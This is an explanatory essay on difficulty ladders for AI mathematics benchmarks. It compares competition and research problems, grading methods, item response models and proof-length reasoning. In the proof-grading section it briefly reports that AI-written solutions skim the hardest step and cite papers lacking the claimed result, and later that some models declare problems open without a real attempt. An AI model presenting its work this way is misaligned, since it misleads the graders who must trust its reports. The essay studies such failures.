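# Research mathematics versus competition mathematics as a difficulty ladder

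## Competition problems, research problems and the collections that grade them

Researchers measure the mathematical ability of AI systems with collections of problems. They usually rank these collections by difficulty, from school contests through the international olympiad to questions from mathematicians' own research. Such a ranking is a difficulty ladder, and each collection is a level. People who use the ladder take success at one level as evidence of how a system will do at the next. How reliable that evidence is depends on whether a research problem is an olympiad problem with more steps or a different kind of task, for which olympiad practice only partly prepares a solver.

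The question matters for supervising AI because developers improve a system by rewarding its correct solutions, which requires someone to identify them. Contest problems come with answer keys, but labeling research problems takes a lot of expert time. For *Riemann-Bench*, Garre, Knutsen and colleagues (2026) had two specialists solve each of 25 research problems from scratch, and one expert estimated that a single problem would take 40 to 50 hours. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on their own unpublished results, recruited 30 referees for ten problems. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected at least two reports on each of 39 AI-written solutions.

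People would therefore like systems trained only on easy problems, which people can label reliably, to succeed on hard ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalization, and people hope for it wherever AI systems take on work that is difficult to check. Mathematics is convenient for testing it because a proof is in principle either right or wrong, even if checking it takes a long time. The hope looks reasonable if research problems are long olympiad problems, but if they are a different kind of task, a good record on easier problems may mean little for research.

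### What separates the two kinds of problem

A competition problem is written for a timed contest and can be solved from a fixed syllabus. A research problem arises in mathematicians' own work, whether it is still open or has an unpublished solution. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the mathematician Shurui Liu compares competitions to chess because the syllabus is fixed, solvers can count on each problem being solvable, and they can practise on a large stock of old ones.

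Liu then lists five ways in which research differs. First, the scope is open. The solver has no fixed repertoire of moves, and a solution may lie beyond every known method or not exist at all. For example, the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms. Second, techniques transfer poorly. Methods from old contest problems work on new ones, but a method that settled one research question often fails on the next. Third, the horizon is long. Proofs run from a few pages to several hundred, explorations take an AI agent days and a person months or years, and one wrong lemma wastes all the work built on it. Fourth, reward is sparse, because it is hard to tell whether a partial result is worth anything or whether a long proof is wholly correct. Fifth, the data are noisy. Papers contain errors, and they record finished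 proofs without the intuition or failed attempts that preceded them.

This list comes from one researcher's experience, not from measurement. It mixes features of the problems themselves (open scope, poor transfer and long horizon) with features of what a learner has to learn from (sparse reward and noisy data). The last two would make research hard to train for even if research problems were just long contest problems.

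A problem's origin does not determine its difficulty either. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains an online catalogue of the many hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős posed. Problem 397 drew attention in January 2026 as one of several that AI had solved. Liu reports that it turned out to be a question from the 2012 Chinese selection test for the olympiad team.

### The collections, from contest to open problem

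The lowest level here is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students. It has 30 problems a year, each with a numerical answer, and contestants have about 12 minutes per problem. According to the forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, the main idea is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar problems, and the hard part is getting the calculation right in time. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research-level questions that AI systems drew from papers, includes the 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 as its easiest comparison set.

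The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has only six problems a year, and contestants write out full proofs. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, with calculus excluded. As Garre and colleagues point out, such a small toolkit lets the setters reward lateral thinking, and a solution often depends on a single insight that a strong contestant can find within a few hours.

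FrontierMath covers the range from university exercises to research. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, created it. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. But Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, which describes the February 2025 version, places research level at Tier 3, with Tier 1 at roughly undergraduate level and Tier 2 at graduate level.

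According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the collection has held 338 problems, all but twelve of them private, since a June 2026 revision that also corrected many faulty problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch several hours, and the hardest take days. OpenAI funded the work and has access to part of the set. For Tier 4, Epoch AI invited several dozen mathematicians to a symposium in 2025 and asked each to bring a problem that tests mastery of a technique from their own research, so each of these problems relies on a technique that at least one person has already mastered.

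*Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorted new questions by a different rule, testing each submission on a panel of AI models. Small or mid-sized open models had to fail the 702 questions of SOOHAK-Mini, and every large open model on the panel had to fail submissions to the harder Challenge part. These levels record what the models of the day got wrong, which may not match how close a question is to research. The contributors' own accounts are more informative on that point. Some used a question they had recently been thinking about, with a key step that a professional could work out but nobody had published as a theorem. Others combined ideas from several specialised papers, because questions drawn from a single paper were no longer hard enough for AI systems that search the literature. A separate part, Refusal, consists of 99 ill-posed questions for which the only correct response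 is to identify the flaw. Olympiad contestants never need that skill, since somebody has checked beforehand that each problem has a solution.

The 25 problems of Riemann-Bench come from their authors' research and routinely took those authors weeks, yet each has a unique closed-form answer, meaning a single exact expression. In First Proof, solvers must instead write a proof. Its contributors supply statements that came up in their work and that they have proved but not published. The human proof could be up to five pages long in the first batch (February 2026) and eight in the second (June 2026). Contributors to the second batch tried their problems on several AI models beforehand, and two candidates were dropped because the answer followed quickly from existing literature. The journal Nature called the second batch the first test to combine research-level questions, absence from the training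 data and formal grading by mathematicians. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) records a third batch, with solutions released on 14 October 2026.

The two collections at the top contain problems that nobody had solved when Epoch AI chose them. For FrontierMath Open Problems, launched in full in July 2026, mathematicians proposed questions that had resisted serious attempts, and an editorial board sorted them into four grades by the significance of a solution, not its difficulty. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines the lowest grade, "moderately interesting", as a problem at least ten years old that two independent teams have tried, and the highest, "breakthrough", as a result that the median mathematician would want to hear about. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 conjectures for their interest and apparent difficulty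 from the 652 problems still open in his catalogue (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). All 68 were open in August 2026. By 29 October, people or AI systems had settled 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page.

| Collection | Size | Source of the problems | What the solver submits | Solution known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 a year | Written for the contest | A number | Yes |
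| IMO | 6 a year | Written for the contest | A written proof | Yes |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 295 | Written by mathematicians for the collection | A short program that returns the answer | Yes |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 43 | Written by mathematicians around techniques from their research | A short program that returns the answer | Yes |
| SOOHAK | 340 Challenge, 99 Refusal; 702 in SOOHAK-Mini | Written by mathematicians and students; Refusal reuses rejected submissions | A final answer; for Refusal, a diagnosis of the flaw | Yes, except Refusal |
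| Riemann-Bench | 25 | Met by the authors in their own research | A closed-form answer | Yes |
| First Proof | 10 per batch, three batches | Proved by the contributors but unpublished | A written proof | Yes |
| FrontierMath Open Problems | Changes as problems are solved | Open problems proposed by mathematicians | An object or algorithm that a program can test | No |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 conjectures | Open problems from Erdős's list | A proof or disproof in Lean | No |

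The last column matters for Liu's list because most collections called "research-level" resemble the olympiad in that somebody already knows each problem has a solution of manageable size. A solver who knows this can give up sooner on approaches that would need a hundred pages. Only the last two rows have open scope in Liu's full sense. Epoch AI guesses that its method could never confirm a solution to between 10 and 40 per cent of its Open Problems.

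### Grading an answer and grading a proof

Final-answer grading, which *MathArena* (2025) describes as the most widely used method, compares the solver's output with a fixed correct answer, typically a number or a formula. It is fast and needs no expert once the answer key exists. In SOOHAK, a language model makes the comparison and receives only the two answers, not the question or the reasoning. The drawback is that a solver who guesses correctly, or reaches the right answer by a faulty argument, gets full marks. The format also limits which problems can be set. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* draws on experience of choosing contest problems and reports that creative problems are surprisingly hard to write when the answer must be a number.

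Proof graders examine the argument. The referees of First Proof's second batch placed each solution in one of four classes: essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The work is slow, and experts can be wrong for a while. After the first batch, OpenAI published proof attempts from one of its models and at first believed that the attempt on problem 2 was likely correct. In *First Proof submissions* (2026), the company withdrew that judgement after outside mathematicians analysed the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues report that AI-written solutions tended to treat the routine parts in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest step, sometimes citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. This pattern makes it easy to misjudge a proof, especially for a grader who rewards thoroughness.

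Computers can take over some of this checking. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and Mathlib is its shared library of definitions and proved results. Yang-Hui He judges in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that mathematicians now trust a proof that passes this check at least as much as the most severe peer review. Someone must still make sure that the formal statement matches the intended question, and the solver must also formalise its proof by writing it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an AI-generated result about distances between points in the plane. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that Mathlib lacked. A failure on FrontierMath Erdős can therefore mean that a system found no proof, or that it found one and could not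 formalise it within the budget.

Open Problems instead pairs each problem with a program that tests a proposed object, for instance by substituting whole numbers into an equation to see whether they solve it, so no one needs to know the answer in advance. Such a program can confirm that an object exists but not that none does, so the collection leans towards constructions and towards combinatorics and number theory.

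### Three accounts of what makes research harder

Extrapolation is correct performance on inputs outside the range of the training data. A system that learned addition from numbers of up to ten digits extrapolates if it also adds thirty-digit numbers correctly. Adding two eight-digit numbers that never occurred together in training is also a new problem, but it lies inside the range, so a correct answer proves less. Competition and research problems have no measure like digit count that shows whether they lie inside the range. Liu remarks that the research frontier is by definition absent from the training data. This is true of the finished proofs, but an unsolved problem can still lie inside the range if a familiar method solves it and nobody has tried that method. Whether a problem lies outside the range depends on which property makes research problems hard, and there are three candidates.

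One explanation for why research problems are harder is that their proofs are longer and deeper. Proof length is the number of steps in a written proof, given a stated library of definitions and results that the solver may use without proof. Proof depth is the longest chain of results in which each depends on the one before. Garre and colleagues describe their problems partly this way, as long chains of reasoning in which every step builds on the last. On this account, the individual steps of a research proof resemble those of an olympiad proof, and the difficulty comes from needing so many of them in the right order. Training on short problems should then help with long ones, provided that errors do not accumulate and the search for a proof remains manageable.

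Another possible difference is the knowledge required. The sample problem from Riemann-Bench is to count certain algebraic structures built from Hahn series, which are infinite series whose exponents may be any real numbers. A gifted olympiad contestant may have the ingenuity to solve it but could not begin without knowing the terms. On this view, the upper levels require more knowledge, and wide reading closes much of the gap. A system would learn how to reason from easy problems but would still lack knowledge it needs for harder ones.

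The third candidate is the need for new definitions and new ideas. A solver makes a new definition by introducing a concept absent from the library. A definition supplied with the problem, like that of a Hahn series in the example above, belongs under knowledge. A new idea is a method or connection that nobody had used on problems of that kind, and it may or may not require a new definition. Abouzaid and colleagues hold that finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks is at least as important as proving things. They have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure that work, so First Proof tests only proofs. Epoch AI hopes that Open Problems will reveal theory-building if it occurs, though only examining the solutions could show which problems needed it. If research is hard because it requires new definitions and ideas, training on competition problems leaves a gap, because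 contest setters choose problems that can be solved with the existing syllabus.

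## Whether difficulty can be put on one scale

A difficulty ladder works only if its levels get harder in the same order for different solvers, whether students, professional mathematicians or AI systems. If the order differs, the problems humans find hard are a poor guide to where an AI system will fail.

Educational testing offers a precise form of this assumption. In the one-parameter item response model, or Rasch model, each solver has a single ability and each problem a single difficulty, both plain numbers, and

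P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The natural logarithm of a solver's odds of success is the solver's ability minus the problem's difficulty. A solver whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. An advantage of one unit raises the chance to 0.73, and two units raise it to 0.88. If problem B is one unit harder than problem A, every solver's odds of solving B are lower than their odds of solving A by the same factor, about 2.7.

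### What would refute a single scale

A single reliable reversal refutes the Rasch model. If one solver does better on A than on B, and another does better on B than on A, each over enough attempts to rule out luck, no pair of difficulties for A and B fits both solvers.

A reversal can occur even when solvers differ in only one ability. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) explains that a two-parameter version of the model also gives each problem a discrimination, which reflects how much the problem reveals about a solver's ability. Discrimination multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty. Suppose problem 1 has difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5, while problem 2 has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2. A weak solver with ability −1 solves problem 1 with probability 0.38 and problem 2 with probability 0.05. For a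 strong solver with ability 2, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.95, so the order reverses.

A more demanding test compares the solvers on each problem. It assumes only that each solver has a single level of ability and that more ability never worsens performance. A solver who does better than another on one problem must then do at least as well on all the rest. If one solver is reliably ahead on A and the other on B, no single ability can explain both results, whatever the shape of the curves relating ability to success.

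A difficulty ladder ranks whole collections of problems, so it can still hold when different kinds of solver disagree about which of two problems is harder in some cases, because disagreements in opposite directions may cancel out in the averages. It fails when they disagree about the order of the levels themselves, for example if contestants find research problems harder than olympiad problems and another kind of solver finds them easier.

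Testing for this needs problems that some solvers get right and others get wrong. *MathDuels* (2026) fits a Rasch model to 19 AI models that write problems for one another. Models do not attempt their own problems, and about 39 per cent of the valid problems were solved by every model that did attempt them. Such problems contribute nothing to the ranking. Similarly, if an AI system solves every problem on the lower levels, its results cannot show whether it finds those levels hard in the same order as people do.

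### Insight, execution and knowledge

Evan Chen grades proofs at the IMO and co-authored the paper that introduced FrontierMath. His blog post *FrontierMath* (vEnhance, 2024) lists three properties that setters often want in a contest problem. It should require creative insight, so that neither an old problem nor a standard textbook technique gives the solution away. It should need little implementation, so that anyone who finds the key ideas can carry them out with pencil and paper. It should also be elementary, because contestants have no reference books and setters do not want to reward specialised knowledge.

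FrontierMath problems require insight, as IMO problems do, but without the IMO's limits on computation and background knowledge. Chen explains that the problem writers imagine a solver with a Python console and plenty of reference text, so they need not hold back on either. If a solver scores lower on FrontierMath than on the IMO, the score alone therefore does not show whether the ideas were harder, the calculations were longer or the solver had never met the objects involved.

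A small invented example shows how this can break the common order. Each problem makes three demands, for insight, execution and knowledge, and each solver has three matching abilities. A solver must meet all three demands to solve the problem. The chance of meeting each demand follows the Rasch formula and is independent of the others, so the chance of solving the problem is the product of the three chances.

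Problem A has demands (3, 1, 1), like an olympiad problem, and problem B has demands (1, 2, 3), like a technical question from a specialised field. A contestant has abilities (3, 2, 1). On A, the contestant's margins over the demands are 0, 1 and 0, so the chance of success is 0.50 × 0.73 × 0.50, or 0.18. On B, the margins are 2, 0 and −2, so the chance is 0.88 × 0.50 × 0.12, or 0.05. A doctoral student with abilities (1, 2, 3) has margins of −2, 1 and 2 on A and matches all three demands of B.

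| Solver | Problem A (3, 1, 1) | Problem B (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Contestant (3, 2, 1) | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Doctoral student (1, 2, 3) | 0.08 | 0.125 |

The contestant finds B harder, while the student finds A harder. The contestant also does better than the student on A and worse on B, so these figures fail the more demanding test as well. Yet on a set split evenly between problems like A and problems like B, the contestant would score about 12 per cent and the student about 10 per cent, so they would look like similar solvers to anyone who saw only the totals.

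The example also shows why contest data alone cannot settle whether difficulty fits on one scale. Suppose that every contest problem has demands of 1 for execution and knowledge, and that only the demand for insight varies. Then every solver does worse as that demand rises, so the contestant and the student agree on the order of difficulty. They disagree only when the set includes problems like B.

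An AI system may have a more lopsided profile than either of these people, since it has been trained on a very wide range of text and can run programs. A solver with abilities of (2, 5, 5) would solve A with probability 0.26 and B with probability 0.61, so it could find technical problems easier than contest problems.

This reversal depends on the product rule, under which no strength can make up for a weakness. Real solvers can sometimes substitute one ability for another. A computer search may replace an insight, and a known theorem may replace a long calculation. If abilities were fully interchangeable, only their sum would matter. The contestant and the student would each have a total of 6, against demands of 5 for A and 6 for B, so both would find A easier. How often the order reverses in practice is therefore an empirical question.

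### Human and AI difficulty orders compared

The most useful evidence comes from school-level problems, because many people have attempted them under the same conditions. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) collects mathematics problems from the Korean college entrance examination, including 339 for which the examiners publish error rates among hundreds of thousands of candidates, and tests a wide range of AI models on those 339. The human error rate explained 27 per cent of the variation in the models' average accuracy across problems when the models answered without extended reasoning, and 18 per cent when they reasoned at length.

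So there is a common order, but it is weak. Part of the drop from 27 to 18 per cent may be a ceiling effect, since the best models made few mistakes with extended reasoning (Gemini 3 Pro answered 99.4 per cent correctly). The points examiners assigned to each problem explained even less, 15 and 5 per cent, but they take only two values, 3 and 4, which limits how much they could explain. Still, the levels of a ladder usually depend on setters' judgements of this kind, and there is little data on human error rates at the upper levels.

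Park and colleagues also found pairs of models with almost equal scores that failed on different problems. One model failed mostly on problems that candidates found hard, while the other solved the hardest problems but missed easier ones. The contestant and the student likewise had close totals but opposite strengths.

Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) report a clearer reversal in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*. They gave puzzles from five families to people recruited online and to three AI models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Nearly everyone could solve the puzzles, so the researchers compared effort instead of failure. They measured effort by the median time to a correct answer for people and by the median number of reasoning tokens (pieces of text about the size of a word) for the models.

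Within a family of puzzles, people and AI models largely agreed on which ones took more effort, with correlations averaging between 0.59 and 0.72. The AI models agreed with one another to about the same extent. But when the researchers pooled all 100 main puzzles, the correlation between people and AI models became negative, between −0.51 and −0.32, because the two groups found different families hard. Arithmetic puzzles, which involve combining four whole numbers to make 24, took people the most effort and every AI model the least. Finding the shortest path through a maze took the AI models the most effort but was easier than average for people.

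If the levels of the ladder behave like these families, checking the order within AIME or within FrontierMath would tell us little about the order between the two. The Korean examination is consistent with this, since it has a single syllabus and the AI models' output grew longer as the human error rate rose, with a correlation of 0.59. This evidence calls for caution, however, because seconds and tokens are different measures, and a puzzle can take a long time without people often getting it wrong. All five families are also far simpler than any level of the ladder.

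The order of difficulty can also differ between AI models, even within a single level. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 100 hard olympiad-style problems, 25 from each of four subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct attempts for three of these models, all from early 2025.

| AI model | Algebra | Geometry | Number theory | Combinatorics |
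|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 29.5 | 29.0 | 49.5 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 48.0 | 49.5 | 38.0 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.5 | 75.5 | 59.0 | 27.5 |

Combinatorics was the hardest subject for all three models, but number theory was the easiest for o3-mini and the second hardest for the other two. Gemini beat o3-mini in every subject, so the difference in how they rank the subjects could come from differences in discrimination. Qwen's results are harder to fit on one scale, because it led o3-mini by about 20 points in algebra and geometry but trailed it in number theory and combinatorics. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each subject had 25 problems with eight attempts at each, and a few unusual problems could account for the smaller gaps.

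Other comparisons give mixed results. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems that human annotators sorted into five levels. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) estimates each problem's difficulty from AI models' answers and finds that the median generally rises with the human level. However, the estimates vary more at the higher levels, and a few groups, such as the easiest geometry problems, don't follow the trend. *RIDE* (2025) compares AI models' accuracy with difficulty ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a site for competition mathematics, and reports a rank correlation of −0.52, which means that models tend to fail more often on higher-rated problems, but with many exceptions.

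Two studies found even less agreement. *M3Kang* (2026) reports no significant correlation between the performance of AI models and that of young students on 114 contest problems. On problems with pictures, most of the AI models did better at the higher levels than at the lower ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimates how hard questions are for AI models by fitting item response models to their answers on several datasets, not all of them mathematical. On most of the datasets, it finds little or no positive correlation between these estimates and human measures of difficulty. Some of those measures are indirect, such as answer length, which may be a poor guide to how hard people find a question.

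Together, the studies support a rough common order of difficulty among similar problems, but give little reason to expect one across different kinds of problems. None of them includes research-level problems, for which human success rates are hard to collect because few people can attempt any given problem.

### Asking an AI model which problem is harder

When human data is scarce, an AI model can rate the problems instead. *ResearchMath-14K* took 90 problems from each of five datasets: its own research questions, AIME, HLE-Verified (a checked version of an expert-written exam called Humanity's Last Exam), and two large training sets, AceMath and NuminaMath. It drew 100 pairs of problems for each of the ten possible pairs of datasets, making 1,000 comparisons. GPT-5-mini judged separately which problem in each pair demanded more knowledge, more novelty (insight) and more procedure (execution),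 with draws allowed.

The authors turned these verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. This is the Rasch curve in different units, with 400 points equal to about 2.3 units of ability. The players here were datasets, and a dataset won when the judge called its problem harder. Each dataset started at 1500. After each comparison, its rating changed by 32 times the difference between the actual and expected scores, so a win over an equally rated dataset added 16 points.

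The research questions finished roughly 400 points above the other datasets on all three measures. A 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 10/11, or about 0.91, so the judge would nearly always call the research question harder. The lead does not measure how much more often a solver would fail on it.

The result could mean that research problems are harder in all three ways at once, which would make it difficult to say which matters most, or that the judge repeated one general impression of difficulty under three headings. The second explanation is plausible because the judge gives all three verdicts together, in response to a single prompt that defines all three measures, and is instructed not to solve the problems fully. A better check would use pairs of problems that differ in only one respect. The prompt includes a suitable example, expanding a large polynomial by hand, which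 takes many steps but no new ideas. If the judge rated such a problem high on procedure and low on novelty, its three verdicts would deserve more trust.

The judge also has to guess the procedural difficulty of open questions, which make up about 59 per cent of the research questions in the full dataset. The prompt defines procedural difficulty as the number of steps or calculations required, and nobody knows that number for an open question. The judge may be guessing from how technical the statement looks.

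*Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence against relying on such ratings. It found that openly available language models were poor at directly judging how hard school mathematics questions are for students. Results improved when the researchers had the models answer as students at different levels and fitted an item response model to the simulated answers, with the correlation with real success rates reaching 0.82 for the oldest students. Comparing a research question with an AIME problem is a different task, and the gap there may be too wide to miss. Still, the findings suggest that asking for an opinion is a weaker method than observing how solvers perform.

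*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) draws the same distinction, between the difficulty that an AI model predicts and the difficulty that its own answers reveal. *ResearchMath-14K* gives some evidence of the second kind. It matched 86 problems per dataset by statement length and measured how much two AI models wrote when solving them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote less on the research questions than on HLE-Verified, averaging about 21,000 and 33,000 tokens, while GLM-5.2 wrote more on the research questions, averaging about 28,000 and 23,000. Both wrote far less on AIME, 7,000 and 6,000 tokens respectively, and even less on the two training sets.

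By this measure the research questions are clearly above AIME, but their large lead over HLE-Verified disappears. Length may understate the difficulty of open problems, though, because a solver that gives up stops writing. When the authors read 100 responses by other AI models to their research questions, they found 25 that made no real attempt. Most of these listed related papers and declared the problem open.

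### Misleading labels and faulty answer keys

Collections often sort problems by source, which is easier to establish than what solving them requires. Source can be a poor guide to those requirements, as with Erdős problem 397, the olympiad selection question that AI solved. Its place in the catalogue suggests research, but olympiad setters had judged it suitable for school students in a timed examination. It probably resembles problem A in the example above, and solving it is mainly evidence of ability at contest level.

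The fact that a problem is open is not a reliable sign of difficulty either. Liu describes problem 728, from the same group of AI solutions, as open but minor, and says it was solved with known methods. A problem can stay open because many people have failed at it or because hardly anyone has tried. Recording the number of serious attempts, as Epoch AI does for its Open Problems, helps distinguish these cases, but it still measures how hard a problem is for people.

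Errors in the problems can also distort a ranking. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. According to its page on the second version of Tier 4, the June revision addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

If the answer key is wrong, a solver who finds the right answer gets no credit, and the problem looks harder than it is. Suppose two levels are equally difficult, and a solver gets 60 per cent of the problems with correct keys right on each. If 10 per cent of the keys are wrong on one level and 40 per cent on the other, the scores will be 54 and 36 per cent. The second level will look much harder only because more of its keys are wrong. A solver can also get credit for a wrong answer by making the same mistake as the person who wrote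 the key.

Faulty answer keys also make solvers look closer in ability than they are, because strong solvers lose the most marks. If a third of the keys are wrong, a solver who could get 90 per cent of sound problems right scores 60 per cent, and one who could get 30 per cent scores 20. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 40, and even a perfect solver scores only 67 per cent. An observer might mistake that maximum for a limit on the ability of AI systems.

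Correcting the set removes much of this, although an AI-assisted review probably works best on problems that AI systems can already solve or nearly solve. Errors in problems that no system can solve are likely to remain uncorrected the longest, and those problems define the top of the scale. Scores from before and after the correction are also not directly comparable, because a rise may come from corrected problems rather than better mathematics.

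## Difficulty as length and depth of proof

On the first account, research problems are harder because their proofs are longer and deeper. If this is right, a strong contestant could justify every step of a research proof when given the steps one at a time, along with the definitions and earlier results each step uses.

### What "long" can mean

A proof that checks 2,000 separate cases is as long as one that builds 2,000 lemmas, each on the one before, but its depth is only one or two rather than 2,000. Several people could divide the cases among themselves, and a mistake in one would leave the others intact, whereas a mistake early in the chain of lemmas would undermine everything after it. Length also depends on how much detail the format requires. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 reportedly runs to about 17 million lines.

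The length and depth of a proof don't include the work of finding it. Liu gives figures for two harnesses, Danus and Pharos, in which many AI agents work on one problem. The agents build a shared graph of facts, which are statements whose proofs a checking agent has accepted. Danus spent about 50 active hours on a problem about matroids, which are abstract structures that generalise linear independence. It proved 3,157 facts, in chains up to 54 deep, but the main theorem needed only 499 of them. Pharos took just under 20 hours to find a new proof of a criterion in algebraic geometry. It proved 273 facts, of which four appear in the final proof. The number of facts is also only a loose measure of the work, because a Danus agent spent around ten minutes on each fact and a Pharos agent spent one to two hours.

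When experts gave Pharos hints at the start, it found the same proof in under 12 hours. The proof was as long and deep as before, so the hints had only reduced the search needed to find it.

Human hours and tokens partly reflect the effort of finding a proof, but both also depend on the solver. A specialist needs fewer hours than someone who must first learn the field, and a wordy AI model produces more tokens than a terse one. Anthropic reports that one of its Claude models used 31 million output tokens to find a new lower bound in analytic number theory. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed for ten results on long-standing open problems would cost roughly $2,000. That figure may leave out failed attempts on other problems.

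The number of years a problem has been open is an even worse measure of difficulty. Alberto also describes how GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, told to spend at least eight hours on a 50-year-old conjecture about graphs, produced a proof after one hour.

### How errors accumulate

The simplest model of a long proof assumes that the solver already knows which steps to take. Each step is right with the same probability p, errors are independent, and a single wrong step invalidates the proof, so a proof of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. If p is 99 per cent and a checker catches 95 per cent of errors, which the solver then repairs correctly, the error rate per step falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000.

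| Steps | Success without a checker | Success with a checker |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| 2,000 | about 2 in a billion | 0.37 |

Small gains in accuracy per step can also let a solver complete much longer proofs. At 99 per cent per step, a solver has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent it has an even chance of completing 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the same argument about the length of tasks that language models can complete in general.

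The assumption of independent errors is doubtful. In the same paper's tests on a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, mistakes in a model's earlier output made further mistakes more likely. This matters for the column with a checker, where an error that stays in the text for a while may produce others, but not for the column without one, where the first mistake is already fatal. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models showed the effect too, but it disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

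Accuracy may also drop suddenly as the number of dependent steps grows. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), GPT-4o Mini, a small and fairly old model, solved every algebra problem with up to four dependent steps and none with five or more. A constant error rate per step would produce a gradual decline, so this drop looks more like a limit on how much the model can keep track of.

Checkers can be prone to missing the same errors. Liu and two collaborators put a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a statement in number theory, through twelve rounds of AI checks without finding a mistake. OSVerify, a system built to check proofs, then found an error. If each round had an independent 50% chance of catching it, all twelve would have missed it only about once in 4,000 cases.

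A catch rate of 95 per cent may also be too high for research proofs. On solutions to First Proof problems, OSVerify rejected at most 62 per cent of the invalid ones while rejecting no more than 5 per cent of the valid ones. It was running on a deliberately weak model, and these figures are for whole solutions, not single steps. But if a checker caught 62 per cent of errors in single steps, a 2,000-step proof would have about one chance in 2,000 of being correct.

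However, many errors do not invalidate a paper's main conclusions. Liu reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints and that experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

Some experiments are close enough to the model to test it. In *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science* (2025), AI models scored 98.88 per cent on single proof steps but only 12 per cent on complete long proofs. If errors were independent, the single-step rate would imply 12 per cent success after about 190 steps. If the proofs were shorter than that, accumulated errors cannot fully explain the low score. Poor planning is an obvious candidate for the rest, since the single-step tasks required a model to choose a suitable lemma but not to organise a proof.

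*ITPEval* (2026) removes almost all planning by having AI models translate finished proofs from one proof-checking language to another. Each doubling of a proof's length roughly halved the chance of success, so length adds difficulty even when the proof is already known, as the first account predicts. The decline is gentler than in the reliability model, where doubling the length squares the probability of success. Starting from 0.5, two doublings would leave 0.06 under that model, compared with 0.125 under halving. One possible reason is that proofs of the same length differ in how hard their steps are, so the long proofs that AI models still translate correctly would mostly be those with easy steps.

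### Finding the route

A solver who doesn't know the route must choose between moves that all look reasonable. Suppose a proof requires 20 choices, each with three plausible moves, only one of which works. That gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible routes, and a solver guessing at random needs that many attempts on average. A solver who picks the right move 80 per cent of the time completes the proof with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115, and needs about 87 attempts on average, while one who picks it 90 per cent of the time needs about eight.

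More computation helps much less than better judgement here. A thousand times as many attempts would let the random guesser handle only about six more choices. For a solver facing 40 choices, raising accuracy on each choice from 80 to 90 per cent cuts the expected number of attempts from about 7,500 to 68. A long problem can therefore become feasible quite suddenly as a system improves, even with no extra computing time.

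These figures assume that the solver discovers a wrong move only at the end. If the solver could recognise every dead end immediately, the 80 per cent solver would need about 25 moves to get through 20 choices, and even random guessing would take only about 60. Checking each lemma as it is proved gives some of this feedback, which is one reason to build a harness like Danus. But the check only confirms that a lemma is true, not that it helps to prove the theorem, and 269 of the facts that Pharos proved played no part in the final proof.

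### Longer reasoning and failure

Data from formal proofs fit the idea that AI models mostly succeed on theorems that have short proofs. In *RLMEval* (2025), a test on research-level theorems, the models' successful proofs averaged between 2.5 and 6 lines of code, while the human proofs in the collection averaged 16.6. Nearly every successful AI proof was still longer than the human proof of the same theorem, so the models did not succeed by finding shortcuts. *TheoremBench* (2026) reports that provers do much better on short local steps than on long chains of dependent results.

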